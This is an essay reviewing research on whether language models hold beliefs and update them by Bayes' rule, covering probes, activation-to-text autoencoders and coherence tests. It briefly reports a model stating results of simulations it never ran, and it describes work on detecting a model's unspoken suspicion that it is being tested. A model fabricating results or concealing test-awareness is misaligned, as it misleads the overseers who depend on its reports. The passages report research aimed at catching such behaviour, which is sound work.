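If interpreters have to assume that a system is rational to find its beliefs, they can't then discover that it is rational. Suppose a researcher trains a probe and penalises it whenever its readings for a statement and its negation don't sum to 1. Training will push the sums towards 1, so the probe's coherence will be evidence about the penalty more than about the model.

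A similar problem affects probes trained without any such penalty. A probe's 0.8 is the output of a classifier, and many other scales would separate true statements from false ones equally well. Raising every reading to the power of 1.68 preserves their order but turns 0.8 and 0.5 into about 0.69 and 0.31, which sum to 1. One incoherent pair of readings may therefore mean only that the researcher picked the wrong scale.

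But even if a researcher chooses the scale to make one pair coherent, other pairs can still show that the assumption of coherence is wrong. Suppose "the shop is open" also reads 0.8, but its negation reads 0.2. Any scale that keeps the readings in order gives 0.5 and 0.2 different values, so the two pairs can't both sum to 1. A researcher can also fit the probe using one rule and test it with another, such as the rule that "it is raining and windy" can't be more probable than "it is raining".

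Similarly, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky could identify particular errors in people's choices only by assuming that those people understood the questions and mostly chose what they wanted. The charge of circularity therefore applies to the claim that a system is broadly reasonable, which the method assumes, but not to findings of specific failures. Davidson accepted this consequence. He held that a creature whose attitudes made no sense at all would have no beliefs, rather than strange ones.

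Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria have a milder form of the same consequence. The less coherent a marker is, the less it counts as a belief, so nobody using the criteria could find wildly incoherent beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues avoid this by leaving coherence between a statement and its negation out of their definition. Their definition is the better starting point for measuring how incoherent models are, provided the models answer honestly.

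### Causal roles without norms

Another approach drops the assumption of rationality. On this view, a state is a belief about rain if the right things cause it and it causes the right things, just as an engine part is a fuel pump because of what it does. Chalmers gives the example of a network that had learned to play the board game Othello. Researchers used probes to find the activity that represented a black tile on a particular square, and changed it to the pattern for a white tile. The network then made moves that suited a white tile.

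This works well in Othello because the rules determine which moves suit which board. In language it is less clear which effects to require. When researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it also advised tourists to fly to Rome to see the tower. But given the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". We can list both results among the causes and effects and still not know whether the model believes that the tower is in Rome. To settle that, we have to decide which consequences a believer ought to draw, and logic is an obvious guide.

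It is also difficult to determine when a model's representation is mistaken. Researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, but other bridges can activate it too. Those activations are errors if the feature represents only the Golden Gate Bridge, but not if it represents a broader class of bridges. The causal facts are the same under both interpretations. Some philosophers define what a state represents by what it was selected for, which in a network would mean its contribution during training. This provides a standard of correctness without a theory of rationality, but only to the extent that someone can find out what training selected the feature for.

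The dependence on theory is clearer for numerical credences. To count as a credence of 0.8 and not, say, a measure of how familiar a sentence is, a state should guide the model's choices between bets and lotteries, as in Nayebi's method. An experimenter can check whether anything in the model fills this causal role, but the description of the role comes from expected utility theory. Someone who identifies beliefs by their causal roles therefore needs the theory to define what to look for, but doesn't have to assume that the model follows it.

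### Translating activity into text

Anthropic's work on turning a model's internal activity into English makes the question of correctness a practical one. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two modified copies of a model to work together. One copy receives the activity at a single token, a long list of numbers, and writes a description of it in words. The other reads only the description and tries to reproduce the numbers. Training rewards the pair for a close match:

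reward = −(distance between the original activity and the reconstruction)²

After training, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80% of the variation in the activity, where always guessing the average would score 0%. Anthropic says in its summary that it chose this design because nobody knows what thoughts the activity encodes, so nobody can directly check a description. Instead, it counts a description as good if it allows an accurate reconstruction.

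A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a correct translation. The two copies could invent a code in which "carrot" stood for rain, and the reconstruction would still be perfect. As with Karl's language, a translation can fit all the data and still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recognise that their objective doesn't require the text to be related to the activity's meaning. They reduce the risk by first training both copies on ordinary summaries of text, and by penalising the writer for drifting too far from its starting style. *LatentQA* instead describes training a decoder on activity paired with questions and answers about it. The answers provide a standard of correctness, but researchers need a source for them.

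The descriptions contain mistakes. For example, a description of a passage about a historical dynasty might mention a king who doesn't appear in the passage. Researchers can catch such errors by reading the passage. They found that the general theme was usually right even when details were wrong.

To test whether a description of a model's internal activity captures something the model uses, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of its activity at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned the rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activity. When they added it strongly enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings of the second line, though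 the method worked only about half the time.

Neither test works for a belief about something other than the passage or the next few words. The researchers particularly wanted to know when a model suspects that it is being tested but doesn't write this down. They call the model's beliefs "unobservable", so they checked whether the descriptions varied as expected. Descriptions mentioned testing more often when the model was reading real tests than ordinary use, and less often after someone had rewritten a test to be more realistic. This is sensible evidence, but it depends on a principle of charity, the assumption that the model is more likely to suspect a test when there are better grounds for suspicion.

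If the researchers had applied the same principle too strictly, they would have rejected one of their best results. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message written in English. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, based on weak and misleading cues. A charitable interpreter would doubt that the model held such a poorly supported belief. But when the researchers looked at the training data, they found prompts translated into English and paired with untranslated replies, which made it credible that the model held this unreasonable belief.

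Lindsey announced in December 2026 that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining networks by breaking them into parts. The team now focuses on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, including ways to detect misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down. One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

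For this purpose, a translation must be right about what the model believes and wants when it misbehaves, though it needn't describe the whole mechanism. Charity is least reliable in those cases, because an interpreter who looks for the most reasonable account of an action may overlook a bad motive or a confused belief. Researchers can guard against this by checking translations against evidence that doesn't depend on charity, such as the training data or the effects of an intervention. They still need a rule that connects beliefs and goals to actions, because without one they couldn't predict behaviour from a translated goal.

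## Whether models update on evidence as Bayes' rule prescribes

An interpreter who relies on charity assumes that a model's beliefs mostly follow its evidence. In a few settings, such as a series of coin flips, probability theory specifies exactly how credences should change, so researchers can check this assumption. Some have compared models' predictions with the correct ones, and others have looked for credences in the network's activity.

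### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Suppose a prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish", although nobody trained it to learn tasks from examples. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, suggest that it learned to do so by predicting whole documents. Each document has a hidden "concept", such as the usual format of a short biography, which affects what comes next. A model that predicts documents well has to infer the concept from the text so far, and it can do the same with a list of examples. For a limited number of concepts, the prediction is:

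P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

To illustrate the formula, suppose a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 80% of the time or one that does so 40% of the time. The probability of heads on the first flip is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. If the coin lands heads, the odds become 2 to 1 in favour of the 80% coin, and the next prediction is 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4, or about 0.67. After ten flips with eight heads, the odds are about 28 to 1 and the prediction is 0.79. The examples have made one concept much more probable than the other without changing any weights.

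Xie and colleagues prove that a language model can infer a concept from the examples in a prompt, even though prompts differ from the documents it was trained on. After "German", a biography would normally go on to the person's occupation, but a prompt that lists people's nationalities might go on to Mahatma Gandhi. The model's best guess becomes optimal as the number of examples grows, provided that each example carries enough information about the concept to outweigh this mismatch. The proof assumes that hidden Markov models generated the training documents, that the language model predicts those documents perfectly, and that the prompt's concept was among those in training. Small networks trained on such artificial documents did learn from examples in their prompts. These results don't establish that GPT-3, which was trained on ordinary text, works in the same way.

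### A test that needs no prior

It is hard to show that a model has broken Bayes' rule without knowing its starting credences. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, avoid this problem by using the martingale property, a requirement that applies whatever the starting credences are. The model's current prediction must equal the average of its possible later predictions, weighted by how likely each is.

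With the two coins, the first prediction is 0.6. It rises to 2/3 if the coin lands heads and falls to 1/2 if it lands tails. The average is 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.6, as the property requires. Suppose a model also starts at 0.6 but moves to 0.7 after heads and 0.55 after tails. Its average is then 0.64, so it can raise its prediction just by simulating the next flip, without receiving any new information.

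Falck and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a drug trial. A company has results for 50 of its 100 patients and asks a language model to generate the other 50 results so that it can decide whether to stop early. If the model lacks the martingale property, its forecast for a patient can depend on whether it generates that patient's result first or last, even though the order has no medical significance.

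They tested models of the time, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, by giving them data, letting them generate more, and checking whether their predictions drifted further than a Bayesian model's would. There were three experiments:

- **Coin flips.** The models saw 50 results from a coin with a 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 chance of one outcome. When they generated 25 more, most stayed within the expected range, with GPT-4 as the main exception. When they generated 100 more, drift was more common.
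- **Numbers from a bell curve.** After 100 numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly drifted, and GPT-3.5 also departed from the Bayesian predictions under other settings.
- **Patients described in words.** The chance of a disease was 0.7 for patients with a symptom and 0.3 for the others. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed after 80 patients.

Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. They note that small errors accumulate in long runs. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. But the failures in the second and third experiments came from shorter runs.

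Their conclusion applies to data whose order doesn't matter, such as repeated flips of one coin. Someone who suspects that the coin may be swapped between flips could follow Bayes' rule and still fail the test. After a run of heads, this person would expect heads on the next flip but be much less sure about the flip a hundred later. The result is therefore evidence that the models don't do Bayesian updating with the right assumptions for the task, but they may still update correctly on other assumptions. Order matters in the hidden Markov models that Xie and colleagues use, and in almost all text.

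### Models that forget old flips

Later experiments support the idea that models treat recent evidence as more relevant. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) examined small open models, which let them read the exact probabilities assigned to "heads" and "tails". Every model favoured heads before seeing any flips. When the prompt stated the coin's bias, with sentences such as "When I flip coins, they land on heads 20% of the time," models without instruction training mostly ignored it and still gave heads a probability of 60 to 80%. Showing the models example flips worked better than stating the bias. Even three flips improved the predictions considerably, though 100 did not make them fully accurate.

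Next came a coin that landed heads 75% of the time for 50 flips and 25% of the time for the next 50. Ordinary Bayesian updating, which counts all flips equally, described the models' predictions poorly. A version that gradually forgets old flips did much better. It keeps a running score for heads, α, and one for tails, β, and multiplies both by a discount factor γ before adding each new flip:

α ← γα + (1 if heads, otherwise 0)

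β ← γβ + (1 if tails, otherwise 0)

P(heads next) = α / (α + β)

If γ is 1, earlier flips count as much as the latest one. The best fit for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.88, so a flip from ten steps earlier counted 28% as much as the latest. For the instruction-tuned version of the same model, the best fit was 0.47, so that flip counted only about 0.05% as much. At that value, the evidence the model retains soon levels off at the equivalent of about two flips, however many it has seen. Gupta and colleagues say that instruction tuning generally lowers γ, but it rose from 0.69 to 0.91 for Mistral-7B, one of the three pairs of models they report.

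They attribute most departures from Bayes' rule to bad starting credences rather than faulty updates. The discount factors don't fit this explanation well, because a bad starting credence soon stops mattering, while heavy discounting distorts every later prediction. Some discounting is sensible if the coin might change, as it did here, but one change in 100 flips doesn't justify giving almost no weight to flips before the last two.

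*BayesBench* (2026) also used 100 flips, one per turn of a conversation, but with a coin that never changed. A Bayesian who starts with no view about the bias should give heads a probability of (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2), which is 0.255 after 25 heads in 100 flips. Smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, and larger ones often moved too close to 0 or 1. The prompt may have contributed to the extreme estimates by asking models to predict the next flip. The best single guess for a coin that usually lands tails is always "tails", so a model trained to give right answers may put nearly all of its probability there without misjudging the coin.

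### Where the prior comes from

Researchers can control a network's prior by training it from scratch. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on several kinds of artificial task. In one, each training sequence lists balls drawn from an urn, and the network must predict the next ball. The training set contains a limited number of urns, so a Bayesian predictor could reasonably consider only those urns ("memorizing") or every urn that could have appeared ("generalizing").

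Suppose that training included only two urns, with 80% and 40% red balls, and that a new urn produces 10 red balls in 100 draws. The memorizing predictor gives red a probability of about 0.4 on the next draw, because 40% is the lowest proportion it learned. The generalizing predictor uses the same formula as for the unknown coin and gives red a probability of 11/102, or about 0.11.

Networks trained on few urns behaved like the memorizing predictor, and those trained on many behaved like the generalizing one. With a moderate number, networks often generalized first and began to memorize only after more training. This is puzzling at first, because memorizing gives better predictions on the training urns from the start. Wurgaft and colleagues explain it as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. A network that memorizes has to store every urn, which makes its strategy more complex, and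 the gain in accuracy outweighs this only after enough training. They treat the network's output as a mixture:

prediction = P(memorizing) × memorizing prediction + P(generalizing) × generalizing prediction

The weights on the two strategies change during training as they would under Bayes' rule. With three fitted parameters, this account almost perfectly predicted the networks' outputs throughout training, including under conditions not used to fit them. It also correctly predicted that the time before a network starts to memorize grows more than proportionally with the number of urns.

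A network can match a Bayesian's predictions without revealing all of its credences. Someone who is sure that a coin is fair gives heads a probability of 0.5, and so does someone who thinks the coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. After one flip lands heads, the first person stays at 0.5 and the second moves to 1. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, distinguish such cases by having a network continue a sequence many times and recording the proportion of heads in each completed sequence. If the proportions cluster near 0.5, the network's implied belief is that the coin is fair. If they are all close to 0 or 1, the implied belief is that the coin almost always lands on the same side.

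Researchers trained a small network on coins with every possible bias and gave it 32 flips, of which 5 were heads. The spread of proportions of heads closely matched the correct one, and when given no flips, the network reproduced the prior used in training. The method requires that the network's predictions not depend on the order of the flips, so it would be less reliable for the language models that failed the martingale test.

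### Updating with written reasoning and code

In most of these experiments the model had to answer at once. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested models that could reason in writing first. One test was the game Twenty Questions, with animals as the answers. Nobody can say exactly how probable a "yes" should be for each animal and question, so the researchers took these probabilities from the model itself and checked whether its later credences followed from them. As an invented example, suppose the animal must be an otter or a penguin, and the model initially assigns them equal probability. It also assigns them the same chance of swimming, but puts the chance of having fur at 0.95 for the otter and 0.05 for the penguin. After learning that the animal swims and has fur, the model should give the otter 95%. An answer of 70% would be inconsistent with its own probabilities.

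The other test used invented proteins and laboratory experiments, so that no model could have read about them. The prompt gave the starting probabilities of eight protein types and the probability of each experimental result for each type. The model chose experiments, received results and updated its probabilities.

Without written reasoning, all five open models tested updated badly in both settings. By the end, the probability they gave to the right answer was at least 30 percentage points below an ideal Bayesian's. Written reasoning, which three of the models supported, greatly reduced the errors. On a simple version of the protein task, the models came very close to the exact answers, and Gemma-4-31B did as well as the ideal Bayesian. It was also mostly consistent for up to ten questions about animals.

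In a harder version of the protein task, no formula gives the answer, so a statistician would estimate it by simulation. Gemini-2.5-Pro identified simulation as the right method, but without access to code it reported results from simulations it had not run. When the researchers let it run Python, it wrote a suitable simulation and matched the ideal Bayesian.

These results are good evidence that some models can apply Bayes' rule when a prompt supplies the prior and the likelihoods. They don't support the proposal that in-context learning is Bayesian inference, because the same models did badly when they had to answer immediately. A student who uses Bayes' rule in a statistics exam may still misjudge evidence in conversation. In the version with code, the Python program did the numerical work, so an explanation of the answer has to include the formal theory the program implements.

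### Belief states inside small networks

If a network updates credences as it reads, its activity may contain them. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, worked out what those credences should look like before they searched for them. They use a simple process that repeats a pattern of three tokens: a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. Someone who starts reading in the middle doesn't know which part of the pattern comes next. The reader's belief state consists of three credences, one for each position, and it changes with every token x:

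new credence in position j ∝ Σ (old credence in position i) × P(x appears and the process moves to j | position i)

| Tokens so far | Next is the 0 | Next is the 1 | Next is random | Probability that the next token is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

After "10" and after "01", the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the belief states are different. The token after next is certain to be 0 after "01", but has only a 1/4 chance of being 0 after "10".

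Three credences that sum to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one position. For some processes, the points for all possible texts form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself. This happens because each kind of token moves every possible belief state into a smaller region, and the next token does the same within that region.

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a process with a fractal of this kind. The network's final layer contains 64 numbers at each token. They used linear regression to find the flat projection of these numbers that best matched the belief states, and the fractal appeared in it. A projection fitted to only 20% of the data also worked on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states so that each text had the wrong one, the shape collapsed to a point, which shows that the method does not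 produce the fractal regardless of the data.

A second process has 36 belief states, and the network represented them differently even though many give the same prediction for the next token. Distances between the network's representations matched the distances between belief states well (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and the distances between next-token predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). The researchers had to combine activity from all the layers to find this, because the last layer did not contain all the distinctions. Under Nayebi's theorem about belief-like memory, a network needs to remember only what its tests depend on, so the researchers found more structure than the theorem guarantees. But regression is a kind of probe, so the result does not establish that the network uses this structure.

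Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, trained transformers with about 2.7 million weights on tasks that have an exact Bayesian answer. In one task, each of 20 items has a different partner, and the network sees the pairs one at a time. After 16 pairs, four partners remain, so each should have a probability of 0.25, which amounts to 2 bits of uncertainty. The network's uncertainty differed from the correct value by 0.003 bits on average. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to pair the items, so the network could not have memorised them all.

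In another task, the prompt describes a new hidden Markov model and then lists its outputs. The network trained on sequences of 20 outputs, where its average error was 0.000075 bits. On sequences of 50, the error rose only to 0.029 bits, which suggests that the network learned a procedure it could repeat rather than a separate answer for each position. But the precision depends on the details of training. A transformer of nearly the same size, which the researchers trained to compare designs, had an error of 0.049 bits even on sequences of 20.

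In the pairing task, removing any one layer increased the error more than tenfold. One attention head, a part of a layer that moves information between tokens, mattered far more than the others. Agarwal and colleagues think this head, which is in the first layer, sets up a separate place for each hypothesis. Many later heads were partly redundant. For the hidden Markov task, the researchers trained a network without attention in its top two layers. Its error was only 0.0016 bits for 20 outputs but 1.79 bits for 50, so late attention matters mainly for continuing the updates beyond the trained length.

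These experiments show that a transformer can learn to update almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires. The training objective favours Bayesian predictions but does not guarantee them, since an ordinary network of the same size without attention failed on both tasks.

### Belief states in language models

Language models learn from text whose generating process is unknown, so researchers can't calculate the correct belief states in advance. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) came close to the controlled experiments by giving Llama-3.2-1B, a small model trained on ordinary text, a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions had roughly the right average and spread. Its internal activity moved smoothly along curves as the average and spread varied.

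The researchers then changed the average from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The model's predicted average adjusted quickly, while its predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. This is reasonable for a reader who isn't sure what has changed. The researchers could also alter the activity in the model's last layer to produce a chosen average, and the spread stayed closer to its correct value when they followed the curve than when they moved in a straight line. Because the last layer directly determines the output, this result shows more about the form of the final estimate than about how the model arrives at it.

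In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched the language model Gemma-2-9B for belief states about language itself. A sparse autoencoder splits a network's activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Levinson looked for groups of features whose activity formed a triangle or a similar shape with more corners, and found 13 candidates. The corners of one triangle seemed to correspond to text in the first, second and third person. A point between two corners might represent uncertainty about which kind of text the model is reading.

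A triangle can also appear when separate features respond to separate kinds of text and the model represents no uncertainty between them. Levinson therefore tested whether a point's position in the triangle predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Five of the 13 candidates passed at least one version of this test, and none of three randomly assembled groups did. This comparison is weak because, with only three random groups, all three would have failed about 29% of the time even if they were as likely to pass as the candidates.

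For the triangle about grammatical person, steering the model towards a corner produced the matching kind of text more often than for any other group. Most of the other candidates scored no better than the random groups. The grammatical triangle passed the prediction test near its corners but failed in the middle, where a mixture of credences should matter most. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, and that seems right.

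### From coin flips to ordinary argument

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew the possible hypotheses and how probable each one made the evidence. Ordinary arguments rarely include this information. For instance, if a model reads that the ground is wet, reasonable people could disagree about how often it rains there and how often a neighbour's sprinkler runs. A researcher can ask the model for its own estimates and check whether its conclusion follows from them, as in the Twenty Questions test, but this only measures whether the model is consistent.

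Text prediction also rewards inferences about documents, which can differ from inferences about the events they describe. Suppose a story's narrator blames everything on rain. A good predictor will infer this habit and continue with "it must have rained", even when the evidence points to the sprinkler. The continuation is a bad inference about why the ground is wet, although the model has updated correctly on the evidence about the narrator. The preference for heads may have a similar source. If people write "heads" more often than "tails", a high probability for "heads" is accurate for text, even though it is wrong as a prediction of coin flips. A model's arguments may therefore violate Bayes' rule even if Xie and colleagues are right about in-context learning.

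Developers can train a language model to update better. Qiu and colleagues (2026) call their approach Bayesian teaching, which Filbry and colleagues describe as fine-tuning that forces Bayesian updates in tasks where evidence arrives in steps. How much this helps with ordinary argument depends on whether the model learns a general way of updating or only the right responses to one kind of task.

Very small networks can transfer an update rule from one setting to another. In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained 45 networks of about 4,000 weights each on three sets of symbols. Each set represented a cause and two effects, like rain, wet ground and open umbrellas. If each effect matches the cause with a probability of 0.8, seeing wet ground gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of rain. Seeing open umbrellas as well raises the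 odds to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%.

For one set of symbols, the networks were never trained to predict the cause after seeing both effects. Their answers were still roughly Bayesian, although their errors were about ten times as large as their average over all cases. When the researchers changed the activity that represented the evidence, the predictions shifted as Bayes' rule implies. The networks had therefore learned something about combining evidence that did not depend on particular symbols. But the new cases had exactly the same structure as the old ones, and two ordinary arguments almost never have exactly the same structure.

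### When incoherent updating affects decisions

Incoherent updating does not always lead to bad choices. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) generalises the martingale property to any model that makes predictions and updates them. The paper doesn't test language models, but its limit on how much money incoherence can lose could apply to them. The model whose prediction is 0.6 now and 0.64 on average after the next flip has a discrepancy of 0.04. The paper proves that with a discrepancy of D, a bookmaker can guarantee taking at most D / (1 + D) of the model's money, which is about 3.8% here.

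Few models deal with such a bookmaker, but many have to decide what to find out next. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to a patient having an illness, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. It expects a blood test to reduce this to 0.60 bits and a scan to reduce it to 0.55, so the scan seems better.

Now suppose the model updates incoherently, so that its average prediction is 0.5 after the blood test but 0.7 after the scan. A prediction of 0.7 has 0.88 bits of uncertainty. Part of the scan's apparent benefit therefore comes from a shift in the average prediction that the model could have predicted before the scan. From a starting point of 0.88 bits, the scan removes only 0.33 bits, so the blood test is the better choice.

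For an exact Bayesian, these two ways of measuring the benefit always agree. Reason and colleagues compared them in eight approximate models on 1,000 artificial problems. Depending on the model, the two measures favored different data in 26 to 80% of decisions, and choosing data without accounting for the drift led to worse predictions on average.

The measure of incoherence showed how much incoherence distorted a model's comparison of the options, but not how much a changed decision would worsen its predictions. Two models were about equally incoherent, but the measures disagreed on 80% of decisions in one and 26% in the other. Each disagreement added 0.030 to the prediction penalty in the first model and 0.0035 in the second. The added penalty depended mainly on how accurate the model was to begin with. Drift that is the same for every option also has little effect on a decision, because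 it leaves the ranking unchanged. If a language model's credence in rain rises by the same amount whichever question it asks, it may still ask the best one.

### Whether idealised theories predict anything about real models

Some critics think we can learn nothing about actual AI systems from theories of ideal reasoners. In an online debate, one critic compared such research to string theory, which deals with energies far beyond those of any experiment. This critic asked for testable predictions about current or near-future systems and said the field had persistently failed to produce them.

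A defender replied with an example based on Solomonoff induction, an idealised theory of prediction that considers every computer program that could have generated the data. Each program gets a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a program 10 bits shorter than another starts with 1,024 times the weight. For the sequence 010101, a program that repeats "01" has a large advantage over one that lists the digits. No computer can do the full calculation, but a real system might approximate it.

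The defender had predicted that language models would do reasonably well, without further training, on sequences generated the way the theory assumes, and reported that they apparently do. Conversely, Peter Bloem showed in 2025 that pretraining a network on similar data improves its performance at predicting text. This suggests that the output of random programs shares some useful structure with human writing.

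Both findings are evidence against the claim that such theories predict nothing, but they are only weak evidence that language models approximate Solomonoff induction. "Reasonably well" is a vague prediction, and the defender admitted that the connection was very loose. Bloem's result may also have other explanations. For example, training on almost any data with repeated patterns might teach a network to copy and compare earlier tokens, which also helps with text.

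The fractal is a much better example of a testable prediction, because the theory specified a complicated shape that would have been easy to rule out. But the network was small and trained on artificial data, and the critic had asked about real systems. The search in Gemma-2-9B comes closer to what the critic asked for, but nobody had predicted which triangles the model should contain, so failing to find any particular one would not have counted against the theory.

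## Whether models' stated probabilities and choices are coherent

Probability theory also restricts the credences a reasoner can hold at a single moment. Researchers can test whether a model obeys these restrictions without waiting for outcomes, because they need only its answers and the logical relations between the questions.

### The largest profit a bettor could guarantee

De Finetti's theorem establishes that a finite list of stated probabilities allows no Dutch book if and only if some probability distribution over all the possible outcomes agrees with every number on the list. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turn the theorem into a measure of incoherence. A computer treats a model's probabilities as prices and searches for the bets with the largest guaranteed profit:

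incoherence = max over bets of [ min over outcomes of Σ bᵢ × (Eᵢ − pᵢ) ], with Σ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and Eᵢ is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The stake bᵢ is negative for a bet against the event. The limit on total stakes stops the bettor from increasing the profit just by betting more.

In one paper's worked example, a model forecast how a stock would move, measured in standard deviations of its recent daily returns. It gave a probability of 0.4000 to a fall of up to one standard deviation, 0.3833 to a rise of less than one, and 0.8167 to a return in either range. The last figure should equal the sum of the first two, which is 0.7833.

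The bettor buys a third of a $1 ticket on each separate range, for 26.1 cents in all, and sells a third of a ticket on the combined range for 27.2 cents. If the return lands in either range, the bettor collects 33.3 cents on that range's ticket and pays out 33.3 cents on the combined ticket. If it lands elsewhere, no ticket pays. The bettor is therefore guaranteed a profit of about 1.1 cents, or about 0.011 per dollar staked.

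This profit equals the distance to the nearest coherent forecast, measured as the largest change to any one probability. Changing the three numbers to 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8055 makes them coherent and moves each by about 0.011. If the coherent forecast were the true distribution, the bettor's average profit per dollar would be at most 0.011. A guaranteed profit can't be higher than the average, so it can't exceed this distance either. The minimax theorem, a standard result about two-player games, shows that some set of bets always reaches this limit.

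### Results for fifteen models

Andrews and Sarkar collected 365,100 forecasts from 15 models, covering 100 stock-date pairs from late 2025. The models saw the stock's previous 60 daily returns but usually not its name. The researchers divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges and asked for the probability of 14 events: each range and each combination of two or three ranges. They asked each question in a separate session, as if it came from a different user.

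The average guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold, from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate (the correlation between the two rankings was 0.91).

When the researchers varied the questions for GPT-OSS-120B, asking about two stocks jointly, or about several days, increased its incoherence. Some increase is unavoidable, because a bettor with more tickets to choose from can never do worse. But the effect remained when they compared sets of equal size that differed only in the logical connections between their questions.

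Forecasts also became less coherent when the user added irrelevant details, such as having had coffee that morning. Incoherence rose most when the user expressed optimism or a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Some of these remarks increased it tenfold. A relevant news headline increased it too. Listing how often past returns had fallen in each range made the forecasts more coherent, but telling the model to count them itself made them much less so. These experiments used one model and one kind of forecast, so they don't establish how much such remarks would affect other models or other forecasts, such as medical prognoses.

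In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested newer models using the law of total probability. Suppose a model thinks a news source has a 0.6 chance of being careful, and that a report from it has a 0.9 chance of being true if the source is careful and a 0.5 chance if it isn't. The model should give the report a 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 chance of being true. If it answers 0.80 when asked directly, its answers conflict.

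Potash asked seven models for such numbers in separate sessions. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct answer differed from the combined one by 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Other models had larger gaps, and asking some questions in three wordings showed that the gaps had different causes. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were equally incoherent on average, but GLM's errors mostly changed with the wording, while more of Gemini's persisted across wordings. Averaging repeated answers would therefore help GLM more than Gemini.

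All seven models were almost perfectly coherent when the prompt stated every probability in a simple problem. They were less coherent when they had to judge a claim with several linked parts from verbal descriptions of unreliable sources. Models that wrote longer reasoning were not more coherent. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro used 16,900.

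### Incoherent answers from coherent beliefs

None of these tests establishes that a model has incoherent beliefs, because a coherent estimate can produce incoherent answers. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, proposed that this happens in both people and models. They asked GPT-4 and three other models of the time about pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather, and combined the answers into sums that should equal zero. One was:

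P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

The sums departed from zero in the same pattern as people's. Sums with equal numbers of plus and minus terms were near zero, those with one extra plus term were too high, and those with two extra were higher still. Larger models' sums were closer to zero.

Zhu and Griffiths explain this with a theory of human judgement called the Bayesian Sampler. A reasoner has coherent probabilities but can't read them off directly. It draws a few samples from them, as if imagining several days and counting the rainy ones, and then corrects for the small sample by moving its answer towards 0.5. With N samples and a correction of strength β, the average answer for an event of probability θ is:

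average answer = (N × θ + β) / (N + 2β)

Suppose N is 8, β is 1, and the underlying probabilities are 0.3 for A, 0.2 for "B and not A" and 0.5 for "A or B". These are coherent, since 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The average answers are 0.34, 0.26 and 0.5, so adding the first two and subtracting the third gives 0.1 instead of zero. Each extra plus term adds another 0.1.

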